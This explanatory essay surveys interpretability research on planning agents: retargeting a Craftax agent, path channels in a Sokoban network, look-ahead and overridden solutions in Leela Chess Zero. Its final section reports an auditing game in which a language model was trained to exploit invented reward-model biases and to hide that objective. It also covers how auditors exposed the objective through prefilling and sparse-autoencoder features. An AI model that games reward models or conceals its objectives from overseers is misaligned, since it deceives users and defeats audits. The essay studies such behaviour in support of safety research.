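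The transplant controls the agent more thoroughly than anything done in the maze, but it required new training for every target, whereas Mini and colleagues needed only to change a number. It also reveals less about the original agent. Changing a few weights was enough to install a new pursuit, and the training penalized changes, which encouraged it to alter few weights. This doesn't establish whether those weights had anything to do with what the agent pursued before. The Craftax author calls the results inconclusive on this point, and suspects that the new weights strengthen reflexes, such as mining coal when coal is near, rather than redirect any long-range planning. The agent also had no common set of goal weights that one could aim at an arbitrary end. It had separate sets for separate tasks, all of which already had some use in the game.

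## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read

Mini and colleagues found where the maze agent's network stores the position of the cheese, but not how the later layers turn that position into moves. In an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have traced most of the steps from the information the network stores to the moves it makes.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are all wall. In the usual training setup, the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

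Guez and colleagues designed the agent's network, a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, in 2019. Like the maze agent's network, it is convolutional, so its channels are maps of the board. It is also recurrent, so it carries a memory, or hidden state, from one step to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels, 96 in all, and runs through the layers three times before each move. With about 1.3 million weights, it is smaller than the maze network. Its training was model-free, meaning that it had no simulator of the game in which to try out moves.

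Guez and colleagues nevertheless suspected that the agent planned, because it solved more levels when it was shown the starting position several times before it had to move. This evidence is only behavioural. In 2024, the research organisation FAR AI released a copy of the network and described it in the forum post *Pacing outside the box*. A reader asked how anyone could tell that the network used the extra time to plan. It might instead be extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would.

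### Probes for future moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, so they gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The researchers could fill in the labels only after the episode had ended, so a probe that predicts them during the episode is predicting what the agent will do.

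Each probe read the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. It had only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself, and it did far better than a probe that read the same square of the raw board. Probes on the Craftax agent had failed a similar comparison, but this one was easier to pass because one square of a raw Sokoban board contains very little information about where a box will go.

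The decoded labels, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from both ends, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that ran into a problem, or the agent reassigned a box to another target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate.

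They then built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the agent had to walk one of the routes, and in the other half it had to push a box along one. At each step they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and until the agent had made the first move of the long route, they also added the vector for that move. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random vectors of similar size also worked in about 30% of the walking levels, so some of the effect may come from merely disturbing the short route.

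Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They used standard levels that the agent cannot solve greedily, and edited the activations more precisely. If h is the list of activations at a square and p the probe's weights for some direction, the probe's score for that direction is h · p. They made the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen value α:

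h′ = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h · p)

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero for the probes that read directions. The table gives each probe's F1 score and the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. An F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The best-case column counts an edit as a success if any of the alternatives worked without getting a box stuck.

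| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Editing the agent's planned path was the most reliable intervention for Bush and colleagues, but it hardly works here. The difference is probably due in large part to the levels. In the purpose-built walking levels, all the boxes are in one part of the board, and the edit affects only the agent's walk to that part. On a hard level, the agent's path depends on which box it is about to push, so its plan for the boxes can override an edit to its planned path.

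The table also shows that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, and far more accurate than chance, yet writing to the activations it reads rarely changes anything. An auditor who relied on accuracy alone would conclude that the network uses all four pieces of information in much the same way.

The box probe correctly predicts more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. But these are moves within a level already under way, and the researchers left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Someone with a copy of the agent could also get the forecast by running it in a copy of the game, since Sokoban has no hidden information or chance events. Reading the plan would be more useful for an agent whose surroundings nobody can simulate.

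The plan explains a habit that would be hard to interpret from behavior alone. The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles, with an F1 score of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, and then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking, the agent replaced many of its circles with waiting. So it mostly walks in circles to gain time for computation, and an observer who inferred that it liked circles would have been wrong.

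### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe can find information in a combination of activations without showing how the network put it there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the channels and weights directly. They found that many individual channels contain the plan in readable form. In one "path channel", a strong value on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right. Other channels do the same for the other directions and for the agent's own steps. Some use negative values for "yes", and most are shifted by a square or so from the real board, but after correcting for these differences, one can read them like a map with arrows.

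Each direction has several path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because a box may cross the same square twice in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the agent has made the earlier push.

The algorithm that fills these maps is in the kernels, the small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values on and around it. One set detects boxes and targets and marks where possible routes begin. A route from a box begins in the direction of a push, and a route from a target begins on the squares from which a push would move a box onto the target.

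Extension kernels then lengthen each route. If the channel for pushes to the right has a strong value on one square, a kernel that works forwards from boxes raises the value on the next square to the right, where the box will be after the push. A kernel that works backwards from targets raises the value on the square to the left, where the box must have come from. Together these kernels encode what a push does, which a planner would normally get from a simulator. Other kernels make turns by passing the value to a channel for another direction. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

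Walls contribute negative values. When a route hits a wall, the negative value travels back along the route through the same extension kernels and switches it off square by square. In one 20 × 20 level, the route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction and weakened that branch. The other branch grew in its place and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the finished plan went through the wall.

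Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their short-term channels inhibit each other and the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested this on a level with two equally good routes. One route gained a slight advantage, and the other disappeared within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

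The rest of the network turns the chosen route into a move. It copies the box's route into the agent's channels, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push, and extends it until it reaches the agent. A few more channels pick out the next step and spread it across the whole board, where the output layers read it. After the move, the new picture of the board removes the step just taken from the plan.

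### How well the account holds up

To check that the plan is mainly in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues ablated groups of channels by replacing their values with ones cached from a single step. Ablating the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, and ablating the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%, about four times as much as ablating the 37 other channels did.

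The agent still solved some levels without its 59 path channels. The substituted values come from a step of real computation, so they may contain the beginnings of a plan, or other parts of the network may make up for some of the loss. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and someone who needed to disable the agent's planning would have to find out which is right.

The team also edited individual channels according to their labels. Interventions on the box and agent channels succeeded 88.1% of the time, more often than edits made through probes. For control, the practical benefit of the finer account is that an engineer can write a move directly into the plan.

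The evidence for pruning is more mixed. In 512 levels, the team looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half its value just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. If negative values cause the pruning, making the neighbour positive should prevent the loss. This intervention prevented it in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also play a role in the competition between directions and help to avoid getting boxes stuck. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

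Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kind of structure. An automatic search found between 28 and 36 path channels in each, both short-term and long-term, with extension kernels that work forwards and backwards. Most of the networks also showed the clear pattern of inhibition between directions. The channels' locations differed between networks, so reading a newly trained agent requires a new search, though the search is now partly automatic.

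All of these networks have the same architecture and learned the same game. The 2024 paper found a plan that influences behaviour in a different type of Sokoban network, one without memory, but nobody has shown that that network uses the same algorithm.

### Larger boards

The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its output layers accept only that size. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, so in the 2024 paper, researchers replaced the output layers with a small probe that reads the next move. The agent then solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training boards. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors of 16 × 16 squares or more, no matter how long they let it think.

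The path channels show why. The values along a route fade as the kernels pass them on, and on a very large board the plan cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. In training, the kernels only had to be strong enough for short distances. If that is the cause, stronger kernels should help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end, which the original network could not solve at 30 × 30 or larger. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got caught in a loop and could not backtrack, and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

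This is probably the best evidence for the account, because it led to a repair that worked on boards unlike any the network had trained on. It satisfies even the strict definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues propose, which requires knowledge of a mechanism to be useful. However, strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that update the hidden state. If the path channels did all the planning, the two changes should have worked about equally well.

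### The missing parts

Taufeeque and colleagues say that they have "partially" reverse-engineered the network. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, which they describe as not very useful. The labelled channels also do not match their labels exactly. A simple formula based on the labels, with features such as future moves and box positions, predicts activations with an average correlation of 66% in the box channels and 51% in the agent channels. The team regards these figures as lower bounds, because the formula is too simple to capture rejected routes or values that build up gradually. The extension kernels look clean when averaged, but most of the individual kernels that the team displays do not show the ideal pattern.

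The agent may push one box part of the way, turn to another and then come back to the first, which saves walking. The researchers can explain how each box gets its route, but not yet what determines when the agent switches between boxes. They also can't identify why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the agent follows.

An auditor would need to fill these gaps, since an unwanted tendency could be in the unlabelled channels or in the rules for choosing between boxes. Nobody has reported such a tendency in this agent or planted one to see if it could be found, so the case doesn't test whether this kind of analysis would find one.

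### How it plans and what it wants

FAR AI studied the network because it was worried about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve some internal objective, which might differ from the one their developers trained them on. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer, and to tell what its true goal is. They have made much more progress on the first aim.

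Even for this agent, the conclusion about whether it searches has changed. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Its probes found no representation of a plan's value, and it concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The 2026 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. It treats the strength of a route in the path channels as the missing value, because strength spreads along a route and determines which route the network chooses. The slides use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

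That caution seems right, since a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, and training rewarded short routes by deducting 0.1 points for every step. To test whether the agent prefers short routes, the team wrote two unfinished routes into its hidden state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer one had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network favours the route that connects first, whatever its length. In normal play, routes grow one square at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and the agent appears to prefer short routes.

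This small result is interesting for auditing because the mechanism selects for something slightly different from what the training rewarded, and the difference is nearly invisible in ordinary behaviour. The researchers found it because they knew the mechanism well enough to construct a situation in which the two criteria favour different choices. The difference is harmless, though, and concerns the choice between routes to the same end.

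The goal itself is much harder to study in Sokoban. Every training level rewards the agent for putting boxes on targets, and the targets are visible on the board. The network begins its routes at whatever it detects as a target. A researcher could presumably erase that signal on one square and write it on another, but this would have the same effect as moving the target in the picture, and we already know from the mouse that follows relocated cheese that such a change reveals little about motive. No known setting in the network could be switched from "boxes on targets" to, say, "boxes against the left wall". The closest thing to a current aim that anyone has probed for is the next target, and editing the network's representation of it worked in only 4.6% of cases on average.

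*Searching for Goals*, a blog post about the Craftax experiments, accordingly calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. FAR AI's earlier work on mazes had the same limit. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. That technically makes it a learned optimizer, but its range of possible goals is too narrow for studying it to reveal much about more capable optimizers.

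Researchers can therefore read and edit this network's plans, but they mostly infer its goal from the rules of the game. A better test would be to train the same network on levels where two goals usually coincide, as the cheese and the corner did in the maze, and then check whether the path channels show which goal it learned.

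## A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

The Sokoban agent usually carries out the plan that researchers read from its network. A much larger network that plays chess also looks ahead in some positions. But in thousands of positions, the right move ranks first partway through the network, and the network then plays a different one.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that searches through possible sequences of moves, guided by a policy network that gives every legal move a probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network by itself in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations on a particular square. A bot that uses a Leela policy network without search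 has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether such a network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

### Look-ahead in solved puzzles

The researchers used puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of play after it. In one puzzle, White's first move puts a knight on a square where Black has to capture it with a pawn. That capture is the second move, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third. A player who doesn't foresee the checkmate has little reason to give up the knight.

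Many puzzles are easy to solve without looking ahead, so the researchers filtered these out with a much weaker network of 390,000 weights. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept those in which the weak network gave each of the player's moves at most 10% probability and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

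For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn. They chose changes that spoiled the right move for Leela but hardly affected the weak network's output, which suggests that the change mattered for a subtle reason. Then they patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, where p is the move's probability:

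log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

About two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move lands also matter, as expected. Among all other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The researchers then found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. For each position, the network computes about 1.5 million attention values, which set how much information flows from one square to another. Setting only the one that links those two squares in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 values together had much less effect.

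A probe that started from the first move's target square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

So the network both represents a future move and uses it. However, the effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the one attention value had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Such puzzles make up 53% of the original set but only 17% of the selected one, because the weak network tends to miss sacrifices, which the opponent answers by capturing on the same square.

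Jenner and colleagues call what they found look-ahead rather than search because they tested only whether Leela represents one line of play, not whether it compares several. They also can't describe the algorithm. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner writes that it was surprisingly easy to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about how Leela works. A reader of the post suspected that the network had merely learned to recognise patterns that span several moves, such as a typical arrangement of pieces where a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate.

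### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe predicted the seventh move's target square more accurately than one on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured on the third move's square, as happens after a sacrifice. It had almost no effect when the fifth move landed on the fourth move's square. The same pattern held one turn earlier in the line, so the network may process near and distant moves in similar ways. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered more in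 puzzles that end in checkmate, and another head mattered more in the rest.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles where it gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compares what each first move leads to. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

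For someone who wants to understand the network, this is good evidence that future moves influence the current one, but it is far less detailed than the account of the Sokoban agent, whose kernels researchers can follow square by square. The main tests also used only puzzles that the network gets right or two-line puzzles in which both first moves are good.

### Forgotten puzzles

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles the same network gets wrong. It uses a technique called the logit lens to find which move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. The technique sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes what remains to the part of the network that outputs the moves. The results make sense as chess. Early layers tend to favour greedy captures, and playing strength rises with depth, from a rating of 609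 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 for the full network.

The network's ranking of moves keeps changing until late in its layers, and the right move may rank first and then drop. In one puzzle, the right move is a rook sacrifice. Its probability peaks at 88% about two thirds of the way through the layers and is still 61% after the second-to-last layer. In the final output it is 12%, behind two safer rook moves that turn a winning position into a roughly equal one.

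Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these. To make sure the network could follow the winning line, they kept only puzzles in which it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

The fairer comparison for this number is with the 23,601 solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues selected with their own filter and the same network. The forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets together. The 22,500 puzzles of the earlier study are less comparable because the published filters differ. Sandmann and colleagues required the weak network to give the first move a probability below 5% and the reply one above 70%, although they describe these criteria as the same as those of Jenner and colleagues. They also used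 the original network, which takes in the previous positions of the game, whereas Jenner and colleagues had retrained it slightly to ignore them.

The total leaves out puzzles that no layer solves, so that figure isn't the network's failure rate on hard puzzles. If the solved set also follows the earlier rule that the first move needs at least 50%, the total leaves out narrow successes too. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary puzzles either, since the results for a general collection of 10,000 imply that the network forgets about 450 of them, or 4.5%.

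### Look-ahead is still there

Look-ahead may fail in these positions, with the right move ranking first only by luck. An early layer biased towards captures will sometimes favour a winning capture without looking ahead, and a puzzle counts as forgotten even if only one layer ranks the right move first. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar to those on the solved puzzles but somewhat weaker. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same single attention value again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

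| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the right move, last layer but one | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the right move, final output | 16% | 80% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

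The last two rows come from the value head, the part of the network that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network played. But in the puzzle position, before either move, its estimate was higher for a loss than for a win. So the network "finds" the right move only in the sense that the move ranks first for a while, and its evaluation of the position doesn't yet reflect the win.

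Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. It is harder to show that the right move depends on look-ahead. To test this, they took the 2,068 of these puzzles in which the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer, and zeroed the single attention value. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them. When they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, which partly backs up the first, the figure rose to 44.4%.

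These are lower bounds, since the information may take other routes. But for more than half of the puzzles, nobody has shown that the intermediate solution needs look-ahead. In some of these, the right move may have ranked first for simpler reasons.

In the clear cases, the circuit affects the output but doesn't decide it. The network adds up the influences on each move and plays the move with the highest total. In one forgotten checkmate puzzle, the right move has a final probability of 5.8%. Zeroing the one attention value reduces this to 1.0%, so that link makes the right move almost six times as likely, yet the network still plays another move. A researcher who measured only the effect on the log odds would correctly report that the link has a causal role, but whether the network plays the right move also depends on the other influences on each move.

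### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check, a capture or both. In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Much of the high share of sacrifices could come from the filter, which favours sacrifices among solved puzzles too. In the general collection, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

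Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed scoring rules from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, for things like the safety of a player's king and the threats each side poses. If c is one of these scores and π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for c is the change it would bring about on average:

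preference for c = sum over all legal moves m of π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers moved towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attacking.

This is only an association, so the team tried steering. For each score, they used ordinary games again to calculate the direction in the activations that would most increase how strongly the final output favored it. Then they pushed the activations on all 64 squares along that direction or against it. The most successful edit was in the second-to-last layer and made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The team chose the edit's strength using the general collection, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles and recovered 71.7% of them. Random vectors were far less effective.

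The right move in almost every forgotten puzzle is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards bold moves might help. The team tested this across 31 of Stockfish's scores. Scores more closely tied to such moves did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety-related scores worked better than this tie would predict. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.

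The objection still has some force, because with the same edit the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general collection that no layer had solved. The edit therefore does more than restore solutions the network had already found, and some of the 71.7% may come from making the network favor aggressive moves in general rather than from removing the cause of the override. The experiment gives good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but it doesn't establish that this preference is responsible in 71.7% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also say they can't describe precisely how the network implements this preference.

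An engineer may not mind, because on the general collection the edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. But puzzles reward boldness, so the result doesn't show that the edited network would play better chess. The edit also changes the network's style rather than what it pursues. Jenner considers it quite unlikely that Leela has a search that someone could redirect to a different goal, and notes in the forum post that Leela could even search without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

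A simpler remedy is to let the engine search as it normally does. It plays the right move in 92.0% of the forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate 128 positions, and in 99.1% when it can evaluate 2,048. Using the policy from the second-to-last layer helps with small searches, raising the share of forgotten puzzles solved with eight positions from 53.7% to 75.3%. But removing the final layer would be a poor general fix, because that layer makes the network much stronger overall.

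The search results also help rule out a fault in the training objective. Training teaches the policy network to match how often a search visits each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned from a target that strongly favoured the solution. A more likely explanation is that safe moves are usually right in ordinary games, and the network also favours them in rare positions where they are wrong.

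An auditor would want to find this kind of discrepancy, though nobody set out to hide it. An auditor who saw only the final moves could tell that the network fails these puzzles, but not whether it lacks the ability or overrides it. Finding the look-ahead circuit wouldn't help an auditor who concluded that the network must act on it. Reading every layer reveals the override, but Sandmann and colleagues recognised the right move because the puzzles came with answers, which most questions about a model's objectives lack.

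### Choosing cases by their outcome

Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to keep only the puzzles Leela solved. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, there is less reason to expect it to represent the best line, and it is hard to look for another line without knowing what it is. The choice is also sound for their claim, which they call an existence proof. To show that a network sometimes looks ahead, researchers can search wherever they are most likely to find look-ahead, as long as their tests would come out negative if it were absent. Jenner and colleagues check this by making comparisons with other squares and with a random network.

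The same selection makes the data useless for predicting whether the network will play the move its look-ahead finds. Because the researchers chose only puzzles that the network solves, it plays the right move in 100% of the cases with look-ahead and in 100% of the cases without it.

Adding the forgotten puzzles makes a rough estimate possible. There are 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so the odds that the network plays the right move are 2.73 to 1, or 73%. By Bayes' rule, finding look-ahead changes these odds as follows:

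new odds = old odds × (share of solved puzzles with look-ahead / share of forgotten puzzles with look-ahead)

Suppose look-ahead is present in every solved puzzle, the most favourable case for prediction. If the 85.9% found in the tested forgotten puzzles holds for the rest, the new odds are 2.73 × (1 / 0.859), or about 3.18 to 1. The forecast rises only from 73% to 76%, so detecting the circuit barely helps predict whether the network will play the right move or forget it. Detection might be more informative in a sample that included puzzles no layer solves, where look-ahead along the right line may be rarer.

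Sandmann and colleagues also chose their cases by outcome, and by how well the network handles the later moves. Their forgotten puzzles are likewise an existence proof, showing that a network can compute a solution and not use it. They saw forgetting in other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests on only one network. How common such overrides are in other kinds of network is unknown.

One crude property of a puzzle, whether it needs a sacrifice, is more useful for forecasting this failure than the circuit is. Among puzzles in the general collection that at least one layer solves, the published shares imply that the network finds the right move but plays another in about 10% of those that need a sacrifice and 3% of the rest. As with the maze agent, this forecast requires no access to the network's activations, though it does require knowing the solution.

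## A language model trained to hide its objective

Unlike the chess puzzles, an audit for unwanted objectives usually has no known answer to check the findings against. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created a case with a known answer by giving a model an objective and asking teams who didn't know what it was to find it. Anthropic calls the exercise an auditing game in its summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

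### The planted objective

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second network, the reward model, to imitate people's judgements of responses, and then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these mistakes instead of giving people what they want.

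Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They would also favour poems followed by a rhyme about the poem, and legal answers that encourage the user to call 911. Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on documents that described all 52 biases as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and held out the other 5.

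The resulting model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore also trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, so that hiding the objective also served it.

### Habits or an objective

The model was trained on 47 biases but also acted on five that were held out. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes could explain why it puts chocolate in an omelette, and separate habits could explain the other trained behaviours in the same way. Those habits would not explain why it acted on the other five biases. Anthropic points out that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models like them, and concludes that the model has the objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

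This argument is incomplete because the same documents describe all 52 biases, so the model might have learned to act out whatever they describe, whether or not doing so pleases a reward model. Another test helps to address this problem. The researchers showed the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer catered to the preference. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the difference between the rates for reward models and for others grew by 11 percentage points over the Haiku model's training. The effect is modest, but it would not be expected if the model had only learned a list of habits.

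All of this evidence is behavioural. Marks and colleagues attribute an objective to a model based on what it does across many settings, and do not require that anything inside the network represent the objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts this approach with the search for goals in a model's internal states. It argues that neither measures goals objectively, because behavioural measures depend on how researchers formalize goals and probes depend on how they interpret internal states.

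The behavioural definition is practical for an auditing game because the people who plant the objective can confirm that it is there without understanding the network, so they can grade the auditors. But the definition does not establish whether the behaviours come from a shared mechanism, from separate habits or from both.

### Four teams

The auditing teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. After an open-ended investigation, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours. They then had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did wrong for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

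The teams had different levels of access, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a newsletter, describes as follows.

| Teams | SAE features | Training data | What revealed the objective | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Features related to reward model biases | Yes |
| One | No | Yes | Answers that the team began and the model continued | Yes |
| One | No | No | Nothing | No |

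The teams catalogued the model's many quirks and asked it to rate its personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, worked better. The team without SAEs wrote an opening that looked like private notes and ended with "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". The model sometimes went on to write that it should not mention reward models.

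The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. A team that found it could read the whole list there, or get the list by asking the model what it knew about reward model biases. Anthropic therefore considers access to the data crucial, and notes that the team without it was the one that failed. But that team also had no SAEs, so the game's results don't establish which lack mattered more. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

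### From a feature to a document

On the fastest team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the training data that revealed the model's hidden objective. The researcher gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and used the SAE to list the features that were active as the model processed it. The researcher then looked at the training samples that activated each feature most strongly to find out what it responds to. For one feature, these samples were about reward model biases and came from the invented documents, so the feature led the team directly to the explanation.

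The researchers noticed that the feature may have connected the prompt and the documents only because both are about unintended behaviour in AI systems. This explanation is simpler than the initial interpretation, that the feature revealed knowledge the model has but doesn't disclose. Under that interpretation, an auditor could extract such knowledge just by getting the model to process text about its own motives and then reading off the active features.

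They tested this with semantic search, which represents texts as vectors and ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Semantic search needs the training data but not the activations of the model under audit. Given the same sentence as a query, it found the documents about reward model biases just as well. So the team's success is good evidence that SAEs can speed up an audit, but not that the audit required looking inside the model.

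Anthropic does give a case where the two methods produce different results. Suppose an auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for text like the omelette recipe returns other recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include features for reward model biases as well as for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and showed that they help cause the model to add the chocolate.

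This is an advantage, since the auditor can start from an odd behaviour without guessing its cause. Yet the researchers made the comparison after the game, when they knew which features would be suspicious. An auditor who saw features for recipes, chocolate and reward models together would still have to decide which ones to follow up. Anthropic accepts that its work doesn't show whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

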